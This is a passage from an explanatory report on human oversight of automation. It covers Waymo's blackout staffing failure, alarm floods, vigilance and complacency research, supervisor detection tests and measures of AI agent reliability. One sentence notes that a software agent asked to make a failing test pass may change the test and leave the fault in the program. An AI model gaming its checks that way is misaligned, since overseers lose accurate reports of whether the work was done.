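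Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals were out by noon, but for the first few hours the cars crossed dark junctions without notable problems. At about 3 p.m. the company began to call some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal. Agents took longer to respond, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

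Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They recorded 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of cases, the vehicle eventually continued by itself. People had to retrieve the vehicles in the remaining cases, including some that had parked out of the way of traffic.

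Waymo cautions that not all of these stops happened at dark traffic lights, and that some may have been due to congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour or routine events such as a crowded merge. It adds that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the vehicle needed the help it received. These cautions are reasonable, but the commission also asked how long the stops had lasted. The filing gives no durations, so a car that blocked a junction for 2 minutes is counted the same as one that blocked it for 40.

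After a city hearing on 2 March 2026, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) reported that Waymo vehicles had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. At least 63 vehicles needed manual retrieval, and first responders moved at least two of them. Waymo also mentioned two vehicles moved by first responders in its filing, but declined to speculate about the responders' experience. The city's account refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure appears to count stops rather than vehicles. According to the filing, 829 vehicles made the 1,593 stops.

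The blackout also overloaded Waymo's hotline for first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called it 31 times. In one case, emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes, unable to tell the company which cars were blocking emergency vehicles. At the hearing, Waymo's representative Sam Cooper acknowledged that the company had not performed well.

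Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The evidence mostly supports him, since Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars' design contributed to the failure, because the software's rule for when to ask for confirmation suited a small fleet and generated too many requests in a large one.

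In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated that another cause may have been an inadequate system for sorting and assigning requests. He has seen other companies use such systems, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone. Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first. A system that treats every car as independent would not account for this. Waymo later told the city that it was creating a way to prioritise operational problems, which is consistent with Smith's explanation but doesn't confirm it.

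Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. At the hearing, the company said it had given hotline staff more training and would keep a line open during large events.

In the earlier example, handling 233 requests a minute would take at least 117 agents, all constantly busy. If the 800 affected cars requested help every 15 minutes instead of every 5, there would be about 127 requests a minute, and the original 70 agents could answer in about a second on average. But reducing requests this way works only for problems the company has anticipated. Marking a blackout on the map, for example, will not help when a flood or an earthquake closes the roads.

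The example is also more severe than the real event seems to have been. It would produce more than 4,000 stops an hour of over two minutes in the blackout area, compared with Waymo's 1,593 in 11 hours.

Koopman argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems, which by the company's timeline was almost an hour earlier. Suspending service also takes time to take effect, because cars returning to the depot may still have to cross dark junctions. The decision therefore needs to come when requests start to surge, before long waits appear.

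A fault within the fleet can also be the shared cause. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A passenger told City News Service, in *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, that he had been trapped for nearly two hours on a ring road with trucks speeding past. His video showed his calls for help repeatedly being cut off. A company that watches only for power cuts and bad weather would get no warning of such a failure.

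### What companies disclose about their staffing

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reports that about 70 remote-assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The 70 include a specialist team that deals with collisions and emergency responders, so fewer may be available for ordinary requests. Waymo published these figures two months after the blackout, and they don't show how many agents were working that evening.

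In its letter to Markey, dated the same day, Waymo gave both numbers but listed operator-to-vehicle ratios among the information it considers confidential. At the San Francisco hearing two weeks later, the company declined to give its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, according to SFCTA.

The bigger gap in the data is how often vehicles need help, which all seven companies refused to disclose, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Without that rate, nobody outside the companies can calculate utilisation, even for Waymo.

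The companies gave various reasons in their letters. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, wrote only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that its rate changes quickly and that companies do not measure it in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. Waymo called its rate a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is not material, because its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers.

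Waymo's last argument is partly persuasive, because a request that a car resolves while still driving may take little of an agent's time and cause no delay. But the requests that caused trouble in San Francisco kept cars stationary until somebody answered. A company could report these separately, along with how long the cars waited. The overall request rate is more useful for checking whether there are enough staff than for judging autonomy. Markey's office presents it as a measure of how autonomous the vehicles are, but a car programmed to be more cautious may request help more often than a less capable one.

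Waymo sets its staffing using records of requests by city and time of day, along with forecasts of trips and mileage. This should work for an ordinary rush hour, but records of normal days cannot show how many requests a rare event will cause.

Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a more direct safeguard in its letter. It monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are. If necessary, it brings in more staff, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available to passengers. The last measure matters most in a large surge, when there may be no spare staff. The letter doesn't say how busy staff must be to trigger these steps or how quickly the steps take effect.

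Markey has asked the federal road-safety agency to investigate remote assistance, as Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. His office has also announced plans for legislation with reporting requirements.

### Alarm floods in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants had a similar problem long before robotaxis. One fault can disturb many connected parts of a plant, and each part can set off its own alarms, which engineers call an alarm flood.

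On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found in its 1997 report, *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, that a valve was closed while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel it could not leave and eventually overflowed into the system that carries waste gas to the flare.

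In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The investigators found that the plant had too many alarms and had prioritised them poorly. They also found that the displays did not help the operators understand what was happening. More staff might have acknowledged the alarms faster, but they would still have needed to work out that a valve was closed.

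A robotaxi that is waiting for help stops sending requests, which limits the queue. A refinery's alarm rate has no comparable limit, because a disturbed plant keeps producing alarms while the operators deal with the first ones, and the disturbance may spread.

Plant engineers responded by setting targets for alarm rates. EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, recommends an average of less than one alarm every 10 minutes for each operator in normal operation. It treats up to 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes after a major upset as manageable. More than 100 in that time is excessive, and operators are likely to stop using the alarm system.

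ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, sets a target of about one alarm every 10 minutes on average. It suggests that one operator should get more than 10 alarms in fewer than 1% of 10-minute periods. At Milford Haven, there were about 125 alarms per operator in 10 minutes. These targets are rules of thumb, and the right level depends on the plant, the displays and the operators' skill.

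The separate target for peaks matters because an average can hide a flood of alarms. A plant with 144 alarms a day meets the average target of one every 10 minutes, even if all 144 arrive in the same hour. A robotaxi company's ratio of cars to agents can also hide a surge in requests. A comparable standard for remote assistance would limit requests per agent both over a whole day and in the busiest 10 minutes.

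### Testing a staffing plan against a surge

Testing a staffing plan requires a limit on how long a machine may wait for help, and that limit depends on where the machine is. A car on the shoulder can perhaps wait 10 minutes, but a car blocking a fire station can't safely wait two minutes. The test has to use the car's actual behaviour; whether a car should stop in a traffic lane is a separate design choice.

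The tester then lists events that could affect many machines at once, such as a power cut, a flood, a faulty software update or a mobile network failure. Some events also reduce the number of supervisors available. About half of Waymo's agents, for example, work in the Philippines. If a network fault cut off half of the 70 agents in the example, the other 35 could clear only 70 requests a minute, fewer than the 100 the fleet sends on an ordinary day.

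For each event, the tester estimates how many machines it would affect and how often each would send a request for help. Small past events can provide the request rate per machine, but coping with them doesn't show that the staff could cope with a large one, because waits in a big pool of agents stay close to zero until the agents are almost fully occupied. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages for this reason, or because its fleet was smaller then.

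A minute-by-minute simulation can then show how the queue develops. For each request, it should include only the agents trained to handle it, and use handling times measured under pressure. It should also stop waiting machines from sending new requests, and allow for machines that block others. The most useful results are how many machines exceed the waiting limit at the worst moment and how long they stay over it, since a daily average would hide both.

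Increasing the assumed size of the event until the plan fails is also useful. In the example, the other 2,200 cars use 73 of the 140 requests a minute that the agents can clear, which leaves 67 for the 800 cars in the blackout. The plan fails if each of those 800 cars sends more than one request every 12 minutes on average. The company can compare that rate with the rates it has seen in real outages.

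A simulation will not show how people behave, so the company also needs a live drill. The company can send simulated requests to the agents on duty without stopping any real cars. The drill should include the first-responder hotline, passenger support and vehicle retrieval crews, because the same event can overload all of them. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that involves local officials as well as developers and covers overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews.

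The drill should also measure how long it takes to reduce demand: how soon the alert sounds, how long someone takes to decide to suspend service, and how long the cars take to get out of the way. If most of the backlog builds up in 15 minutes, as in the example, a decision that takes 55 minutes comes too late. The plan should specify the request rate at which the company will suspend service, name the person on each shift who can order the suspension, and identify places where the cars can park without an agent's help.

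## Testing whether a supervisor will notice a rare failure

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars sent a request when they needed help, so the agents knew something was wrong. Other failures come without a request, such as a drone drifting off its route or a valve sticking while its indicator looks normal, and somebody has to notice them. People miss such failures both when they are busy and when they have very little to do.

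In 2009, the crew of Northwest Airlines flight 188 flew 150 miles past Minneapolis, their destination. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues give this as one example of automation contributing to low vigilance. They also cite research in which air traffic controllers who reported high boredom reacted more slowly and performed worse.

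Low workload can cause supervisors to miss failures in several ways. People with nothing to do turn to other activities, like the safety driver who was looking away from the road before an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018. Those who keep watching may have less attention to give. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit a light workload, which would leave too little when the workload suddenly rises. A supervisor who has found nearly every odd reading harmless will also reasonably want stronger evidence before treating the next one as a failure, and so may miss a real failure that shows only weak signs.

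### Boredom or mental effort

*Vigilance and Target Detection* traces research on this problem to the Second World War. The best-known experiments were by the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know how long a radar operator could keep a reliable watch. He had people monitor a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small, equal steps. Occasionally the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to report it. In a two-hour session, people missed more double jumps after the first half-hour than during it.

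Researchers call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. Much of the later research has also found it within 30 minutes, and it can appear within 5 minutes when the task is demanding (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020, *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*).

Researchers still disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) summarises Hancock's view that typical laboratory displays cause it by boring people and taking away their sense of control. Displays in real control rooms do not necessarily have these effects, so the decrement may be smaller there.

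The other explanation is that watching for rare signals is hard work. Grier (2003) challenges the traditional view that such tasks are tedious but undemanding. On this account, the watcher has to keep making judgements without a rest, which uses up mental resources. Warm and his colleagues have argued that automation makes a decline in vigilance more likely, however good the display is, because it turns operators into monitors.

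The dispute matters to designers because more work should help a bored supervisor, but a mentally exhausted one needs less work or a break.

Kelley and colleagues asked 22 US soldiers to watch a map in a drone simulator and press a key when a symbol changed or a threat appeared. Each soldier did two hours at 4 events a minute and two hours at 19. At the slow pace, accuracy fell from about 92% in the first 15 minutes to 88% in the next 15, and then to roughly 80% for the rest of the session. At the fast pace, accuracy averaged about 91%, with no significant decline.

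The experiment is weak evidence that boredom causes the decline, though it is better evidence of how soon performance can fall. The overall difference between the two paces was not statistically significant, and when the soldiers repeated the task on another day, their accuracy declined at the fast pace too. Even the slow pace included 480 events in two hours, far more than many supervisors see.

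### Consistent automation and competing tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied people who had other work to do while automation did most of the detecting, whereas Mackworth's participants had one thing to watch and no machine to help them. Forty people took part in two experiments, each completing four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives the details of what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 participants.

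Each person tracked a target with a joystick and kept the fuel tanks at the right level by hand, while the automation monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every 10 minutes, a gauge went out of range. Usually a red light came on and the automation corrected the fault. When the automation missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had 10 seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. The experimenters told everyone that the automation was imperfect and asked them to focus on the two manual tasks but also to catch any fault it missed.

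| Automation | Faults it caught in each 10 minutes | Faults left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9, alternating | 2 and 7, alternating |

After the first 40 minutes, people using variable automation were detecting more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the detection rate of those using constant automation stayed low. Whether the constant automation missed two faults or seven made no significant difference, though the groups were small. The results suggest that consistency led people to miss failures, even when the automation was consistently poor. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people form an early opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way and then stop revising it.

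For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off without changing anything else. People who had worked with constant automation detected more faults than before, but still did worse than the others.

The effect also required the competing tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whichever automation they had.

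Automation that misses at least one fault in eight is much less reliable than most systems in use. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also limit performance with automation that is at least 99% reliable, but they did not test this. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

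### When checking less makes sense

Complacency means checking automation less than its actual reliability warrants, so a low detection rate does not prove it. Checking a gauge takes time away from the joystick, so a test for complacency has to establish how much checking is warranted.

Suppose a look at a gauge takes 2 seconds and a fault causes harm only if it lasts a minute. A supervisor who looks every 30 seconds spends 7% of their time on the gauge and sees any fault with about half a minute to spare. Looking every 5 seconds would take 40% of their time and give at most another 25 seconds of warning, so looking every 30 seconds is a sensible use of attention. A supervisor who looks every 5 minutes because nothing has gone wrong all week is complacent, unless faults are so unlikely or so minor that the time needed to look every 30 seconds would be better spent elsewhere.

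In this example, how often the supervisor should check the machine depends on how long a fault can safely last. The machine's reliability affects whether it is worth checking at all.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* makes this calculation more formally for a flight simulation with one automated task. Its model assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention, and the best pattern of checking was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to earlier experimental data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, which the paper interprets as inconsistent with complacency.

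People missed failures in the 1993 experiments, but it is less clear that they were checking too little for the job they had, partly because they were told to focus on the other two tasks. Before calling a supervisor complacent, an assessor needs a record of where the person looked and a standard for how often they should have looked.

### Hours with almost nothing to do

Drone supervisors may go for long stretches with nothing they must do. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had people supervise simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, with an input required every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Hart (2010) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*. Thirty people worked three at a time in a mock control room, each supervising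 four vehicles that searched for targets. They had snacks, magazines, the internet and each other's company, and cameras recorded what they paid attention to.

The required tasks took up 1.87% of participants' time, or less than five minutes in four hours. Participants actually worked 11.4% of the time on average, because they created searches and revised plans when the tasks didn't require it. They worked about the same amount whether the system required an input every 10 minutes or every 30. They still spent almost half of the session distracted, and paid less attention to the screen as the hours passed.

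Distraction hurt participants' performance less than might be expected. Hart found that people who paid closer attention generally did better, especially at tracking targets, but four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The second-best performer scored only 1% below the best by periodically switching his attention back to the vehicles. Mkrtchyan and colleagues report that he was distracted about 45% of the time, compared with 10% for the best performer.

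His strategy worked because much of the task could wait and the system alerted him when it needed input. A button blinked when the computer had a new plan, and other requests arrived in a chat box. Cummings and colleagues found that participants generally reacted faster to system-generated events over the four hours, even as their attention declined. Checking back every few minutes may be enough for that kind of work, but it would not catch a fault that triggers no alert and causes harm within seconds.

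*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limitation. In the experiment, 18 people monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. After about 10 seconds, up to three other vehicles closed in. Participants reported how many there were and where they came from, using camera views, a vest that vibrated to show each hazard's direction, or both.

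People rated their situation awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone than with the car. When they used only the screens, their average awareness score was 16.0 for the drone and 21.3 for the car. This difference may not apply to aerial vehicles in general, because the drone task had 14 possible hazard positions instead of 8, and the drone's display had no side views. The vest improved awareness scores without significantly increasing workload, but the experiment was too small to rule out an increase.

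Wang and colleagues sounded a tone at the start of every hazard and set no time limit for the report. They measured how well people felt they understood a hazard they already knew about, which is useful for designing a warning. They did not test whether anyone would notice a hazard that the automation had missed, when neither the tone nor the vest would alert them.

### Designing a detection test

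A useful test recreates the conditions in which the supervisor would have to notice a real failure. The tester inserts failures without warning, as rarely as is practical and late in a shift, while the supervisor is doing their usual other work. Kelley and colleagues note that drone operators often work eight-hour shifts. Their experiment and Hart's each lasted about four hours, so neither can show how people perform in the last hour of an eight-hour shift.

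The tester should insert a failure that does not set off an alarm, such as a camera image that freezes or a vehicle that slowly leaves its route while its status light stays green. This can be done in a simulator, or in a copy of the live data while a second person watches the real machines. Supervisors should know that tests will happen over the coming months, but not on which shifts.

The tester also needs to decide beforehand what counts as detecting the failure. The supervisor should have to report the problem within a time limit based on how quickly the failure would cause harm, and a later report should count as a miss. A glance at the frozen image should not count as a detection, because people can look at something without realising that it is wrong. This procedure tests only noticing, so separate tests are needed to find out whether the supervisor can then take over in time, or would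 accept a wrong recommendation from the machine.

Inserting many failures in one session to save money inflates the score, because after the first few failures, people expect more. They look more often and need less evidence before they report something. Each failure also breaks the monotony and gives them practice.

Laboratory experiments have this problem too. Grier notes that signals usually make up 2% to 5% of the events in a vigilance experiment and may be rarer in real work. In the 1992 report, people with constant automation detected more failures after the experimenters switched it off and left them to handle all 16 faults in every 10 minutes. Having seven failures instead of two had no significant effect, but even two in 10 minutes is 12 an hour. A supervisor who sees one failure a month has much less reason to expect another.

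If a session has to include several failures, the tester should report the first one separately. Suppose supervisors detect 60% of first failures and 95% of later ones. The 60% is the better estimate of detection in service, and it may still be too high if people suspect a test. No test can reproduce the rarity of a failure that occurs once in ten years, so inserting one failure every few weeks is a reasonable compromise.

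### How many detections a claim requires

Suppose a company wants to claim that its supervisors detect at least 95% of failures. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the chance of detecting *n* failures in a row would be 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. To make the claim with 95% confidence, the company needs a run so long that this chance is no more than 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

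The company therefore needs 59 detections in a row. Twenty in a row would be too few, because supervisors who detect only 90% of failures would detect all 20 about one time in eight.

| Detection rate claimed, with 95% confidence | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

Before starting, the tester has to choose how many tests to run and how many misses to allow. If a company keeps adding tests after a miss until the total looks good enough, it has less than 95% confidence in the result.

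Supervisors who detect 99% of failures would still have a 45% chance of failing the 59-test plan by missing at least one. With 93 tests and one permitted miss, their chance of passing rises from 55% to 76%, so the longer plan may be worth running if the company expects its supervisors to do well.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and represent the work they are meant to cover. Testing one alert supervisor 59 times tells you little about their colleagues, so it is better to test 59 people once each, or as many people as the company has. Even then, the result is an average, and a few people may still miss most failures. The result also applies only to the kinds of failure tested, since people who always notice a frozen image may not notice a slow drift. At one failure per eight-hour shift, 59 tests take 472 hours of supervision. That is a good reason to run the tests during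 ordinary shifts, but not to put all 59 failures into one week.

### How well the remedies work

Kelley and colleagues suggest rotating supervisors between tasks at set intervals, though they did not test this, because accuracy had dropped after half an hour of watching. Their results point to shifts of no more than 15 to 30 minutes, but Bainbridge's plant operators spent about that long getting a feel for the process before they took over. Rotation that fast probably suits watching a map for new symbols better than supervising a process that develops over hours.

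Kelley and colleagues tested a second task, in which soldiers kept the drone's camera on a target, and also tried brief exposure to bright blue-green light. Neither had a clear effect, but the final groups had only five or ten people, so the experiment could not show that the remedies were useless. In the 1993 experiments, people missed failures when they had two other tasks and detected them efficiently when they had none, which is a reason for caution about adding work. In Hart's experiment, busier people were better at finding and destroying targets, but their interventions made the automation worse at tracking the targets. Extra work is more promising when it makes the supervisor look at the machine rather than away from it.

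The evidence that inserting artificial failures helps supervisors notice real ones is indirect. People in the 1992 report detected many more failures when the automation's reliability varied, so occasional artificial failures might keep supervisors checking. The benefit may last only as long as the insertions continue. A company that inserts failures should measure detection at the same rate of insertion, but with a different kind of failure from those its supervisors have practised on. It also needs a rule that supervisors treat every failure as real, or they may respond slowly to a real one that they mistake for a test.

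Mkrtchyan and colleagues used attention alerts to try to give everyone the habit of the second-best performer in the earlier experiment. Nine people each completed two four-hour sessions, one with chimes that sounded more often and then less often in a regular cycle. The chimes did not significantly change performance, and average scores were slightly lower with them. Some participants found the chimes confusing because they were already paying attention. The nine participants were distracted only 12% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The most distracted person scored above the group average with the chimes and below it without them. However, his own score was lower with the chimes, and that session was also his first.

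Those chimes followed a fixed schedule. A system that measured attention could sound an alert only when it was needed, but brain activity is not yet a dependable measure of attention. Kelley and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in one type of brain wave between the slow and fast tasks (averages of 0.849 and 0.855), but the direction of the difference contradicted earlier research. *Investigating Mental Workload Changes in a Long Duration Supervisory Control Task* (2015) explored brain imaging as a way to detect unusual attention states when high workload follows a long quiet period.

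Cameras are simpler, and three people who classified attention from a sample of Hart's videos agreed completely. But an alarm that sounded at every distraction would constantly interrupt people who were doing well, since most of the top performers in that experiment were often distracted. It would make more sense to time how long the supervisor has looked away from the machine and base the limit on how long a fault can safely last. In the gauge example, the alarm would sound after 30 seconds.

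## Finding the problems the automation cannot solve

A detection test can include only the failures somebody has thought to insert, so the tester first needs to know where the automation is likely to fail. Engineers can list the sensors and motors that might break, but it is harder to list the problems that the automation will misdiagnose or plan for badly even when every part works as designed. No stored rule fits these problems, so they call for what Rasmussen called knowledge-based behaviour.

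### Why harder problems defeat automation

Automation usually applies a prepared response, which engineers may have written as rules or a model may have learnt from examples. The response works in situations like those its designers anticipated. *Behind Human Error*, which examines accidents in medicine, aviation and other fields, argues that all instructions are brittle when someone follows them by rote. It is hard to write instructions that cope with new situations, adapt to special conditions or allow recovery from a mistake in the instructions.

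Ordinary results can hide this brittleness, because a machine may build up an excellent record without leaving the conditions its designers planned for. The brittleness appears when a complicating factor arises, which is any difficulty beyond the standard way of handling a situation. The factor can be as small as an ambiguous instruction or as large as several faults at once. Whether a difficulty is a complication depends on the responses available. A dark traffic light is routine for a robotaxi that has a rule for it, but The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no script for as the company expands to more cities.

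Some problems have no correct answer until somebody decides which goal matters more. During an operation, high blood pressure improves the oxygen supply to the heart muscle, while low pressure reduces the heart's work and limits bleeding. A device can hold the pressure at a target, but the target depends on the patient, the procedure and what the anaesthetist and surgeon agree.

The competing goals may not appear in any document. *Behind Human Error* describes a hospital weekend when the anaesthetist in charge had five emergency operations to staff and a team of four doctors, including herself. The team also had to be ready to start a major trauma case at less than ten minutes' notice. She committed everyone to the waiting patients, partly because most trauma cases arrived late in the evening and she wanted the team free by then. No trauma patient came, and many of the staff thought the situation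 typical. A scheduling program that minimised waiting times might have made the same choice, but it would not have accounted for the risk unless somebody had assigned a value to keeping a doctor free. Job descriptions rarely explain how to make such tradeoffs, so a designer who works from written procedures is likely to leave them out.

Automation can also solve the wrong problem. If a tank leaks, a controller that lets in more liquid to keep the level steady is working as designed, but someone still has to find the leak. During the San Francisco blackout, each Waymo car sent a question about one junction when the underlying problem was the power cut. A software agent that has to make a failing test pass may change the test and leave the fault in the program.

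These failures are easier to manage if the machine stops and signals that it needs help, but detecting that a problem is beyond the machine can be as hard as solving it. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods, an engineering psychologist then at Westinghouse, criticised developers who judge a machine by whether its answers are usually correct and leave the user to catch the wrong ones. He asked how much expertise a person needs to recognise a situation beyond the machine's capabilities, and thought researchers knew very little about this.

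Even a machine that stops can leave the person poorly prepared to take over. Woods quotes an account of a program that lays out integrated circuits. If it finished with five wires unconnected, the engineer who had to complete the job didn't know why the program had placed everything else where it did, and so had to rethink the layout from the beginning.

### Technicians working with an expert system

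Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who found faults using an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. *Behind Human Error* describes this type of design, in which the program controls the diagnosis. The program displays questions, the person supplies the data, and eventually the program offers a solution. The designers assume that the program can solve the problem by itself if it receives correct data.

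Roth and her colleagues found that this arrangement was very brittle when complicating factors arose. Work can leave the program's expected path because the fault is new, the conditions are unusual, the person follows an instruction incorrectly, or the program has a bug. The program needs help in all of these cases, but its designers gave the person no part in the diagnosis.

So it matters whether the user is passive or active. A technician who passively supplies data may enter a wrong reading and have no reason to question the diagnosis that follows. One who reasons about the device is more likely to notice that the questions no longer make sense. But the question-and-answer design has no place for that reasoning, so the technician has to do it separately while continuing to answer the program.

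*Behind Human Error* also cites an experiment by Smith and Goodman (1984) that helps explain why passive instruction-following is fragile. People assembling an electrical circuit made more errors when their instructions only listed the steps than when the instructions also explained how the steps related to the circuit's structure and function. People often have to fill gaps in instructions, which requires understanding the device.

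A designer who tests an expert system with correct data will overestimate how well it works in use. The test should include the people who will use the system, and some cases where they enter wrong readings or misunderstand its questions.

### Reliability in 2026

The expert systems of the 1980s could not attempt most of the problems that AI systems now solve. Current agents can write software, find its faults and run experiments on tasks that would take a skilled person hours or days. Designers therefore need to ask whether a machine can solve a problem and how reliably it does so.

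One widely used measure comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates the difficulty of a task by its length, meaning the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR runs each model on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. This horizon does not measure how long the model can work by itself, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people.

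METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The 80% horizon was about 3 hours, or 3 hours 6 minutes according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the length of task the model can handle to less than a fifth.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 50% figure therefore shows that the model reached the top of the measurable range, but not how far beyond it the model might go. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took people 8 hours or longer (METR, 2026).

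Many supervised systems need a success rate well above 80%. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two figures for Mythos Preview, gives a task length of about four minutes at 99%. This extrapolation is very rough, but it suggests that a model that often completes two-day jobs may be highly reliable only on very short ones.

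The figures also suggest that failures depend heavily on the task. If errors occurred at a constant rate, a model that completes 80% of 3-hour tasks would complete only about 30% of 16-hour tasks, but METR's estimate is at least 50%. This gap could also arise because agents correct some of their errors along the way. But METR also found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

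Once designers have identified the tasks that the automation always fails, they can assign them to a person from the start. Tasks that it fails only sometimes cause more trouble, because the automation may complete one in testing and then fail at it in use.

METR's results probably overstate how reliable agents are in most jobs. Its tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Their performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A job with vague or conflicting goals is likely to resemble the messier tasks.

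OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined the tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents in their everyday work and estimated how long each would take a person. In the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated at 4 to 8 hours. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents still needed significant steering, especially on complex tasks.

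OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, and it used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded. The figure counts both rescues and minor changes of direction as interventions. The company also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may be where unnoticed failures are most common. Even so, the result shows that tasks counted as successes can include a good deal of human work. If a company measures its success rate with people helping and then removes them, it should expect a lower rate.

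People also have to divide their attention among the interventions, since by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

### Listing and combining abnormal situations

To map the gaps, a tester first writes down the conditions the automation should handle. For a delivery drone, these might include wind speeds, landing sites and other air traffic. For a software agent, they might include the programming languages it works in and the systems it may change. The tester then looks for ways each condition could fail to hold.

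*Behind Human Error* notes that developers often design new technology around textbook scenarios, so the design documents are a poor source of abnormal scenarios. Repair records, near misses and the people who already do the work are better sources. The tester should ask these people when they depart from the procedure and what they are trying to protect by doing so. Their answers can reveal conflicting goals that nobody has written down. The tester should also include cases where the obvious description of the problem is wrong, such as a tank that is leaking even though its level is steady.

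The tester decides in advance what would count as an acceptable result in each situation, which may be a solution, a safe stop or a prompt request for help. Deciding afterwards makes it too easy to accept whatever the machine did.

A machine that can handle each complication alone may fail when two occur together. A drone might handle a strong wind by flying more slowly and a low battery by taking the shortest route home, but in a strong headwind the slower flight could drain the battery before the drone gets home. With 20 possible complications, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Testing every pair separately may take too long, but a scenario with 5 complications tests 10 pairs at once, so 21 carefully chosen scenarios can cover all 190.

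When the machine fails one of these scenarios, the tester removes complications one at a time to find the cause. If the machine stops at the first complication, the tester also needs to test the others separately, since the machine never reached them. The tester can leave out combinations that cannot occur in practice.

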